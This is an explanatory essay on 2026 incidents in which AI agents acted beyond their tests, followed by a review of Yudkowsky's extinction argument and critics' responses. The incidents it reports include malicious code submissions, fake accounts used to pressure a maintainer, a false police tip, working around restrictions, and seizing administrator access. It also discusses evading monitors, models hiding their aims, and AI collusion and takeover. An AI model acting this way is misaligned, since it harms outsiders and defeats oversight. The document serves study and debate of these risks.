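The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem on July 28. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and misuse filters off. Agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, spread across 10 of the runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute attributing 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

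In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer refused the code and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute then searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, and is building live monitoring into future tests.

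Mythos 5 was trying to solve the challenge it had been set, so this too is weak evidence that it had a goal of its own. The attempt, which failed because one person said no, is better evidence that the model planned around what people would believe, since fake accounts are useful only if the maintainer thinks they belong to other users.

Four other incidents involving Claude look similar but had a different cause. Anthropic explains that an outside partner built the tests and that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 then uploaded a malicious software package to a public collection, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an unreleased model attacked systems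 belonging to others. Because an agent that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is following its instructions, these cases offer little evidence about its initiative, but they show how people can lose track of what an agent is connected to.

On October 9, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, that the company had not intended. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

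In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October.

In the website cases, the agents again took initiative in choosing their means. These cases also show that an agent can cause trouble for strangers with little ability. Haiku 4.5 needed only a web form that accepts messages from anyone. In the past, such accidents were limited mostly because AI had no access to such forms.

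Anthropic has since added a program that monitors agents for attempts to escape a test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that when the program detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitors would have helped in July only if staff had switched them on and acted on the alarm, whereas Anthropic's program stops the agent without anyone having to act.

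### How common such behaviour is

A few dramatic cases can't show how often agents overstep their instructions. In the British test, agents did so in about one run in twelve, but one of the seven models took nearly all of those actions, so the average is a poor estimate of any particular model's rate.

Anthropic searched its own records for more cases, covering 481 million transcripts according to The Next Web. Anthropic reports that the search found the four incidents from the misconfigured tests again and no other case of similar severity. Serious cases therefore seem rare. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would miss an agent that cheated without leaving its sandbox. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, so the result also depends on how well Claude judges its own conduct.

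A per-run rate can mislead when agents can communicate. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July, and only about 1,200 of them exchanged messages. Within that group, one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. Testing agents one at a time would miss this effect.

### How Yudkowsky and Kaplan read the incidents

In their September 2026 anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues treat the summer's events as an important part of the change since the book came out. They adopt Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that started up one after another before OpenAI wiped them out. In their summary, the agents chose leaders, pressured each other, gathered resources, made sacrifices and investigated "their own mortality". They also complain that OpenAI was slow to admit what had happened, and that the August investigation revealed a much worse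 incident than the first announcements had implied.

Much of this agrees with what the outside investigators found, including the leaders, the pressure and the sacrifices. "Mortality" fits their findings less well. The agents built a system to track when their computing environments would reset, but Wijk and colleagues connect this to keeping their work going and to cheating, since the agents hoped a reset might erase incriminating records or replace the program they had to attack. Several agents also ended their own runs when they thought they had nothing left to gain. This fits an agent that values staying in operation only as a way to finish a task, which is how both Russell and LeCun describe the coffee robot.

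In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviews Kaplan, a computer scientist who reaches the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky's. Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and teaches at Stanford. He calls it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. The comparison doesn't cover agents. He wants people to focus on nearer risks, such as cybersecurity and who is liable when a product does harm.

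Kaplan's description fits the incidents well. They were cybersecurity failures, they raise obvious questions of liability, and no published account gives a reason to think that any agent resented people. But Yudkowsky doesn't expect resentment either. In his account, an AI harms people because they are in the way of something else, and the July agents did treat Hugging Face that way. Kaplan's objection works against a popular picture of AI revolt but leaves the argument about indifferent machines largely unanswered.

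Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, holds a view closer to Yudkowsky's. In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a "major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The first claim is easy to defend, because these agents acted when they had no prospect of lasting control, while the earlier calculation suggests that an agent with bad preferences and good judgment would have waited. OpenAI paused some of its training in response to the attack. Whether there will be more warnings depends on whether agents get better at judging their chances before developers remove the faults, and the incidents don't show which will happen first.

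These incidents also can't show what a superintelligence would do. The July agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, sometimes overwrote each other's work, and spent days on a problem they had already solved. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of those still running wrote that they would wait for the service to come back. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of earlier cases, concluded that agents were nowhere near able to withstand a determined effort to shut them down. A more capable agent whose only fault was the same persistence without regard for limits could do far more damage during a task, but it would have no reason to continue afterward. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires an agent that still wants something after its task is over, and none of these incidents clearly involved one.

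The six days after the attack are the least documented. Between July 13 and 19, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of a service. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to cover this period, and Platformer notes that OpenAI has described it only briefly.

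## Why he thinks lost control could not be regained

Hugging Face stopped the July agents by revoking their access, and OpenAI ended the test about a week later. Yudkowsky argues that nobody could do the same to a superintelligence. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. Yudkowsky expects the first lasting case to end in human extinction. He also thinks people can't rehearse for loss of control, because any AI weak enough to practise on safely differs from the one they would eventually face.

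### How a superintelligence would win

He explained the mismatch on *Bankless* with Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its moves may not be perfect, but no human can find better ones. He calls this efficiency, after the idea in economics that a share price already reflects anything you know about the company. A superintelligence would be efficient compared with all of humanity, at everything, not only chess. Anyone who thought they had found a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken.

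The AI would also be quick. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for the website Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports the claim that machines could think thousands of times faster than people. If an AI thought a thousand times faster, it could do about nineteen years' worth of human thinking in the week a government might need to agree on a shutdown.

The AI would first act in the physical world by paying someone to follow emailed instructions, but later it would not need people. In Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), Yudkowsky describes an AI that builds its own infrastructure so that people can't switch it off, and compares us to an Aztec meeting a far more advanced ship. He said on *Bankless* that a smart AI "doesn't announce itself", so people would not know a fight was going on.

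The book turns this into a story about an AI named Sable, which gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights, runs the copy where nobody is watching, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. Kraus thinks the case for extinction depends on three questions that the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. On the second question, he objects that intelligence is not the same as power. People could make a takeover harder at each obstacle Sable faces. Companies could guard their weights better and act on warning signs, and cheap, fast language models could read everything a stronger AI writes.

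The chess analogy supports Kraus here. A decent human player will beat Stockfish if it starts without enough of its pieces. Against an AI, people start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. Yudkowsky answers that an AI that hides its aims doesn't have to attack from a weak position, because it can wait while companies give it the resources it lacks. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether monitors would notice the hidden aims, and nobody can yet say whether they would notice them in a superintelligence.

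It is also unclear how fast such an AI could invent the machines it needed. Kraus reports the book's answer, which is that the AI would simulate experiments, learn more from existing data, design with wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a lot of time but doubts that it would make self-copying microscopic factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Hotz, writing as geohot, made a similar point after his debate with Yudkowsky. He wrote that a superintelligence won't be able to crack the keys of AES, the US government's encryption standard. He expects many other search problems to stay hard too, including designing tiny diamond robots on the first attempt.

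Cryptographers built AES to resist shortcuts, though, and nobody designed chemistry that way. Living cells also show that self-copying molecular machinery is possible, but not how quickly anybody could design a new kind. If the AI had to rely on ordinary robots and factories, it might still win, but people would have much longer to notice.

Kraus also complains that the people in the story are oblivious to the danger. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as soon as its training ends, yet its makers don't seriously test its safety and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. He calls this seriously implausible for a world with AI that capable. Events in 2026 only partly support him. Companies and governments do test their models, but OpenAI took about eight weeks to stop agents that some of its staff had seen reaching the internet.

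### Three reasons why indifference would kill

An AI could take control and still leave people alone, so Yudkowsky needs a further argument for why losing control would lead to extinction. According to ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats*, he told *Hard Fork* that something very powerful and indifferent to you will generally destroy you, whether or not it means to. He gave three reasons for this on *Hard Fork* and *Modern Wisdom*.

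People might die as a side effect of an AI's expansion. If it keeps building power stations and data centres, it will produce heat faster than the Earth can radiate it away, or its structures may block the sun. The following rough calculation is not Yudkowsky's. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If that use doubled nine times and the energy came from nuclear power, the waste heat would add about 8.5% to the heat the Earth has to shed. This would warm it by 5 or 6°C before any climate feedbacks. Nine doublings would take about two centuries if energy use grew at 3% a year, but nine months if factories copied themselves every month. The physics is sound, but the danger depends on industry being able to grow that fast and the AI having no reason to stop it.

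People might also die because the AI has a use for their bodies or for the resources they need. On Modern Wisdom, Yudkowsky mentions burning organic matter for a short burst of energy and using our atoms for construction. Human bodies are a negligible part of the matter on Earth, so the AI's use for farmland and sunlight is a more persuasive reason than its use for our bodies.

Finally, the AI might kill people to stop them from creating a rival. We might be unable to defeat it ourselves, but we could use nuclear weapons or build another superintelligence that could. This motive doesn't depend on a shortage of land or energy. However, the AI could remove the threat without killing anyone, by taking away people's chips and weapons. If it is indifferent to whether people live, it will choose whichever option is easier or more certain to work.

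All three reasons therefore depend on the AI caring very little about human survival. If it cared slightly, and sparing people took almost none of its resources, they might survive under its control but never regain their own. Yudkowsky intends his argument about goals to rule out even slight care, but none of his three reasons shows that training would fail to instil such a small preference.

### Why there would be only one try

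Yudkowsky holds that nobody can build a superintelligence by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it. Most engineers, by contrast, learn by failing. If a program crashes, someone changes a line and runs it again, and when early aviators crashed, other people went on trying to fly. Yudkowsky posted his fullest account of this argument on May 4, 2026, as *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which relies on three historical cases.

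In 1976, Viking 1 landed on Mars, where no technician could reach it. Its designers had therefore made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, NASA sent an update to help the ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, including one for this mistake. Yudkowsky argues that a distant machine is still out of reach even when it has a system for fixing errors, because an error can disable that system. For an AI, the system would be the developers' ability to retrain it or shut it down.

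Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had seeped past a valve for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test hardware in vacuum chambers, but no ground test reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

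The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 after studying the lessons of the First World War. French planners thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. Germany got through fast enough to win. France had tried many things, but together these were a single attempt, and France could not go back to 1929 and extend the forts.

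Yudkowsky applies these cases to the way people would test an alignment method. They can try it only on AIs that would not kill everybody if it failed, but then have to rely on it with an AI that could. That difference is a reason to doubt that the results carry over. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may be the same person both times, but they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

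In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo explained why this is worse than anything a rocket engineer faces. He described a space capsule whose software contained a variable that was always 1 in tests and became 0 only with astronauts aboard. Much of the other code depended on that variable, and nobody could read the code. Tests of such a capsule would reveal little about a real flight. AI models already try to work out whether they are in a test, which rockets don't do.

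Yudkowsky thinks experience with weaker systems will help, but not enough. He says NASA's knowledge is the reason Mars Observer nearly worked. He does not claim that AI must become superintelligent overnight, or that engineers should align it by pure mathematics without experiments.

His examples also include successes. Viking 1 was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it ran for six years before someone broke it. One commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try at invading France, and the invasion succeeded. Another commenter, a former aerospace engineer, looked at cubesats, small satellites that universities often build. Until about 2009, roughly half never made contact or went dead within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, largely because teams could buy parts that had already flown and a few serious companies launched many copies of the same design. Retries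 therefore helped a lot, though beginners succeeded about half the time without them.

Having only one try therefore makes failure permanent without making it likely. Yudkowsky argues that failure is nearly certain because nobody understands neural networks well enough. He writes that good engineers sometimes succeed at unforgiving projects because they take on only those that ought to work for well-understood reasons. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that safely reversed ageing would refuse, and Yudkowsky thinks an equally sensible engineer would refuse to build a superintelligence today.

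### The exchange over "oneshotness"

Yudkowsky devoted much of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* to people who, in his view, go to great lengths to misunderstand him, and he called some of them "disaster monkeys". Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, opened the discussion in the comments by collecting passages he thought the essay answered. In one, Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of sliding between two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. In another, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, notes that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures."

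Habryka considered the passages straw men. A commenter who agreed compared them to an exchange in which Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob replies that she is downplaying how earning money helps people pay rent. Bob responds as if Alice had asked whether selling paintings would help at all, when she asked whether they would sell enough. Other commenters thought the passages were mostly fair because they were written in 2022 in response to *AGI Ruin*, which is much more negative about what experiments can teach.

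Sam Marks, first author of the study in which teams searched for a model's hidden aim, was among those Habryka quoted. He replied that at every level of AI ability there is some chance of a catastrophe from which people can't recover, so there will be critical tries. But he said work with weaker AIs can lower that chance substantially, through alignment research, stronger defences for the world, and useful work by the weaker AIs themselves. He said Yudkowsky often points out how some of this preparation could fail, without addressing the best reasons for expecting it to help. The essay had not changed his mind, he said, because their disagreement is about quantities and it contains no argument that would settle them.

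Kokotajlo tried to define "first critical try". A try is "critical" if failure is already unacceptable, and it is more of a "first" the more it differs from everything that came before. The tenth flight of an identical capsule with new astronauts, for example, is hardly a first try. He expects several first critical tries during an intelligence explosion, because each generation of AI will help build the next, and one misaligned generation could be enough to cause an unacceptable failure.

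If he had to account for only one such try and the usual optimism about big projects, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. If two independent tries both had to succeed at those odds, failure would be more likely than not. The table extends his arithmetic and adds two illustrative cases that are not his.

| Number of critical tries | Risk stays at 1/3 each time | Risk starts at 1/3 and halves each time | Risk stays at 5% each time |
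|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 95% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 90% |
| 5 | 13% | 48% | 77% |
| 10 | 2% | 47% | 60% |

The figures are the chances of getting through every try. In the first column of results, survival becomes hopeless after a few rounds. In the second, people learn enough from each try to halve the risk, so their chances level off at about 47%. The two columns illustrate the disagreement between Marks and Yudkowsky, who both accept that critical tries will come but differ over how quickly preparation reduces the risk.

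Kokotajlo added poor understanding, company secrecy and above all the race between companies, and put the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if they race through an intelligence explosion as planned. His overall probability of catastrophe is lower because governments might agree on rules that change the conditions. Very realistic tests would make a later attempt less like a first try. Monitoring, layers of backup and rewards for AIs that cooperate could make success on that attempt less critical. Asked about interpretability, he said much of his remaining hope lay there, since it might let people catch a failure early enough to keep it an ordinary one. Somebody objected that the company would carry on anyway for fear of its rivals, and fail later.

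A commenter, Matthew, asked whether every extinction threat gives people only one shot, since extinction is always irreversible. The most useful answer was that a try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further tries. People might launch several missions against a distant asteroid before it arrives, but switching on a superintelligence may itself prevent anyone from trying again.

### Is there a line between before and after?

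The one-try argument assumes a point beyond which people can't recover, and several critics deny that this point is sharp enough to matter. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the most detailed case against it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that their critics say it will destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues argue that a long continuum separates powerless AIs from those that could easily take over. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. AIs, they argue, will pass through the same range, able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and people can find and fix problems as they go. They compare this to breeding cleverer humans by genetic engineering over many generations, which would give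 observers plenty of chances to adjust. They add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing what went wrong, without discovering any general solution to alignment.

Clara Collier had raised the same objection in her *Asterisk* review. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to it, quotes her as saying that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal." Kraus also finds no explanation in the book of why AIs weak enough to study should be so cleanly separated from the first ones too powerful to stop.

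Yudkowsky answers that continuous change doesn't guarantee enough time to respond. The German army crossed the Ardennes one battalion after another, and Mars Observer travelled smoothly until it failed. One commenter on his essay put this in terms of control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. What matters is whether the system drifts faster than anyone can detect and correct the drift. France misjudged both how fast the German army would advance and how fast its own forces could respond.

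This is a good reply to the claim that gradual progress must be safe, but it doesn't establish how fast AI will improve or how fast people can fix its failures. Suppose people need six months to discover and fix a new kind of failure. They would get about ten rounds of repair if AI took five years to cross Microsoft's part of the continuum, but only one if it took six months. Yudkowsky would add that an AI with bad preferences and good judgment might behave well throughout that period, leaving people nothing to repair. Microsoft is a weak comparison in that respect, because its human employees can refuse orders, leak plans and testify in court.

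### Whether AIs would hold one another back

Many superintelligences might seem safer than one, since they could police each other. Kraus suggests that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a full superintelligence appears, and that many of them might oppose a takeover. Hotz's prediction that AIs would betray one another in a single encounter also supports this view, and he is "99% sure" of it for complex systems acting under time limits. MIRI researchers had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate by reading each other's source code, but Hotz replied that source code is the last thing he would hand over in a negotiation.

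In a note to his essay, Yudkowsky argues that if nobody knows how to align any of these AIs, they will negotiate a nearly Pareto-efficient deal, one in which no party can gain without another losing. The deal would exclude people, because the AIs could collectively do better by using the Earth and its sunlight for themselves.

A small example, not taken from either man, shows what the two predictions mean for people. In it, two equally strong AIs want the same 100 units of resources, and people need 10 of those units to survive. A war would destroy 40 units, so each AI can expect 30 from fighting. Each gets 50 if they split everything, or 45 if they first set aside 10 for people. Two AIs that care nothing for people will therefore agree to take 50 each. But if one of them values human survival at more than 10 units, it will insist on sparing people, even if all 10 units have to come from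 its own half.

By this reasoning, one AI with fairly good preferences could save everyone if it was strong enough to be part of the deal. Yudkowsky rules this out in his note by assuming that nobody can align any of the AIs. Kraus questions this assumption, writing that alignment may be easier than the book supposes and may not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

If Hotz is right that the AIs will fight each other, they won't unite against people, but a war between superintelligences could easily kill people as a side effect. His prediction also concerns a single encounter. AIs that deal with each other repeatedly can punish betrayal, which makes cooperation worthwhile even if none of them hands over its source code. AIs that cooperated with people would protect them, but neither prediction includes that kind of cooperation.

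Hotz's other reassurance is that machines will gain power slowly. In 2023 he estimated the computing power of all machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations a second) and that of all human brains at 160,000. Machines would need about sixteen doublings to catch up, which would take more than sixty years at his rate of one doubling every four years. His total for brains assumes 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, for each person, a figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. An AI also wouldn't need to match all of humanity's computing power, since no government or army uses more than a small part of it.

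### The charge that nothing could prove him wrong

Barnett and colleagues' broadest complaint is about Yudkowsky and Soares's method, which they call closer to theology than to science. They say the two men support their theory with parables and afterwards find whatever present AIs do compatible with it, attributing a chatbot's threats to alien drives and its friendliness to training that taught it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, they argue, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

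They also reject the evidence that the book's online supplement does offer, such as models that blackmail, cheat on coding tasks or flatter users. They point out that people do all these things, so the examples suggest human drives more than alien ones. One reader replied that this hardly matters, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. The extinction argument requires that an AI's preferences leave people out, but not that they be alien.

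Another reply addresses the good behaviour itself. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* argues that today's leading models probably know when someone is testing them, and that an AI may not attempt a takeover unless it knows it could succeed. This is the problem of the waiting AI again. The reply also concedes part of the complaint, because a theory that expects good behaviour until the end gains no support from that behaviour either.

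The charge fits some parts of Yudkowsky's case better than others. His 2022 warning about training against a detector of bad thoughts was a clear prediction about ordinary systems. It could have failed, but OpenAI's experiments confirmed it. Nobody can safely test the last steps of his case, which concern whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity or spare it, as Yudkowsky himself insists. Nor can anyone test in advance the opposite claim, that repeated patching will keep working all the way to superintelligence.

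It is hard to justify great confidence in a claim that can't be tested, even if it may be true. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. If this requires that nothing prevents it beforehand, alignment fails, and the AI wins, and each step has a 95% probability once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 86%. To reach 99.5%, each would need to be above 99.8%. Kraus thinks uncertainty also counts against being confident that humanity will survive, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

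Yudkowsky disputes that uncertainty should pull the estimate towards the middle. He argued this in May 2026 in a debate with the anonymous lab director, which Shapira (2026) had announced in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* Someone with no idea which lottery numbers will come up can still be confident that a particular ticket will lose. In the same way, he thinks, people can be unsure what a superintelligence would want and still be confident that it would not want them alive and flourishing, because so few of the possible goals include that. But developers choose the training data and rewards to produce a particular kind of result, and Pope thinks they mostly get it. If he is right, a good outcome is far more likely than the lottery comparison suggests.

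## How his case compares with other published positions

Many people in AI give a "P(doom)", their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is among the highest, and he proposes one of the most drastic remedies. Some well-known researchers share much of his worry but consider catastrophe less likely. Others think he is wrong about what intelligence is, or about how quickly AI can change the world.

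### How certain he is

The 99.5% figure comes from Yudkowsky's first meeting with Kevin Roose, who reported it in a September 2025 New York Times profile, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*. The profile also reports that Yudkowsky later came to dislike such figures, complaining that people used to trade dates for superhuman AI like astrological signs and now trade probabilities of everybody dying. If the chance is large and nobody knows when it will happen, he told Roose, "deal with it. Stop making up these numbers."

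Other people have therefore had to estimate how sure he is. In *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called MIRI "kind of cagey" about its figure and guessed at 95–99%. Differences between probabilities this high are larger than they look. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1, so moving from the first to the second takes about as much evidence as moving from 65% to 95%.

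Yudkowsky is vaguer about dates. In February 2025, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

Yudkowsky did give dates when he was younger. A Guardian critic recalled in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) that he had claimed nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He was about 20 then and already sure that a new technology would soon kill everyone, so the failed forecast is a reason to discount his confidence now. It doesn't refute his case about AI, which has different premises, and the critic added that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Yudkowsky now refuses to give dates, which avoids another such miss but also gives outsiders less to check, and this is part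 of the complaint that nothing could prove him wrong.

### The halt he wants

Yudkowsky proposed his remedy in *Time* in March 2023. More than a thousand people had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI stronger than GPT-4, but he declined to sign because he thought the proposal was too weak. He wanted governments to agree to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, including military ones, and to track every chip sold. He also wanted them to limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and to lower the limit as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

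The 2025 book has essentially the same plan. Alexander describes a treaty among leading countries, inspections for anyone who gathers many chips, and a cap of perhaps ten chips for private individuals without a licence. Under the plan, military strikes are a last resort, but the coalition should carry them out even if the target threatens nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the halt to last for decades. They tentatively suggest using the time to make people more intelligent and so more likely to solve alignment.

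The plan would also ban research into more efficient algorithms, because better algorithms would gradually make any limit on chips ineffective. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers halve the computing power needed for a dangerous AI every year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they might miss 100 chips in a small room.

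Yudkowsky makes no exception for companies that put safety first. According to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, he and Soares want even Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever, to close. Yudkowsky told Roose that he has a lower opinion of OpenAI's leaders than of the rest of the industry, and a higher opinion of some Anthropic staff, but that the law should treat every company alike.

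Roose saw essentially no chance of such a treaty. He wrote that the Trump administration wanted faster AI and that, without an obvious catastrophe, the benefits would always look more real than the risks. Alexander thinks countries that agreed on a ban could enforce it, as they have enforced other arms agreements, but he finds little in the book on how to get them to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares ask leaders to say publicly that they are open to a treaty, and ask everyone else to spread the word, protest and vote.

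### The positions side by side

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks that led to today's AI. Bensinger and colleagues quote two estimates by Hinton, a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and a risk of more than 50%. The higher figure is his own impression, which he lowers because other experts are less worried. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives his estimate as 10–20%.

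Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. He gave his figure in September 2026, after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger admitting that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is among the doubters, as are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

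| Who and when | Stated likelihood | Main reason | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023–2026 | 99.5% in one remark; now avoids giving figures | Nobody understands neural networks well enough to align a superintelligence, and people get only one try | Ban it worldwide, with military strikes as a last resort |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | About 10% for an AI takeover within a year; a "coin flip" on the fastest path | AI may soon automate AI research, and training rewards agents for high scores however they get them | Stop improving algorithms until companies fix their security, then coordinate between countries |
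| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Loss of control "probably" within a couple of years, unless companies slow down substantially | Companies may fully automate AI research in 2027 | Slow the companies down |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% for extinction; over 50% before he allows for other experts' views | Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones | Spend far more on safety research |
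| Yoshua Bengio, April 2026 | No new figure (20% in 2023) | Training gives AIs hidden goals and teaches them to please people | Build AI that predicts honestly and has no goals; sign a treaty on its use |
| Evan Hubinger, November 2025 and September 2026 | Over 10% for extinction within a decade | Today's models are fairly well aligned, but people won't be able to check later ones | Work on the hard problems now, with AI's help |
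| Steven Pinker, October 2026 | No figure; rejects the scenario | Intelligence is not a single quantity, and knowledge requires experiments | Rely on ordinary safety engineering |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | No figure; think such figures too unreliable for policy | AI spreads slowly, and people can keep control of it | Make society more resilient |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | No figure for catastrophe; about 20% for AI better than any expert before 2029 | The evidence for an intelligence explosion is thin | Not pause yet |

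These figures cover different events over different periods, so they can't be ranked, but they help explain why people who share a worry want such different things. Suppose better monitoring, tighter security and more research together halved the odds of catastrophe. For someone who had put the risk at 50%, it would fall to 33%, and for someone who had put it at 5%, it would fall to about 2.6%. For someone who had put it at 99.5%, it would still be 99%. Alexander writes that MIRI regards such measures as "like trying to protect against an asteroid impact by wearing a hard hat", which makes sense at the odds he attributes to MIRI.

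Most researchers are much closer to the lower figures. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the Guardian critic cited, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction was 5%, and 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot. This difference may arise because thinking about the question makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

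### Whether greater intelligence brings power over people

Pinker rejects an early step in the argument. In autumn 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate over some of his social media posts, and Pinker answered with an open letter containing four arguments. The first is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however clever it is, it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. He says people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine.

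Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his own case relies only on the everyday sense of "intelligent". He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He listed times when Pinker had expected progress to stall. In 2022, for example, Pinker doubted that larger models would stop failing at simple problems, such as adding one trophy to two on a table. GPT-4 could do that, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

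Alexander also argued that mental abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists find this in people, rats and primates. The AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those tasks.

Pinker has a poor forecasting record, and because abilities are correlated, it is unwise to count on any particular one staying below human level. But models can improve greatly overall and still have gaps. On the *TASTE* test of research judgment, for example, newer models did no better than older ones. The mathematics doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments either, since proofs don't require them. As Kraus also argued, the need for experiments would give people more time, but an AI can run them too, or pay somebody to do it.

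Narayanan and Kapoor make a more detailed case that separates inventing a method from building products with it and from adoption, the slow process in which organisations change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the flow of work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want proof of safety. They think people will keep control through familiar means, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs, and that overseeing AI will become a large part of many jobs.

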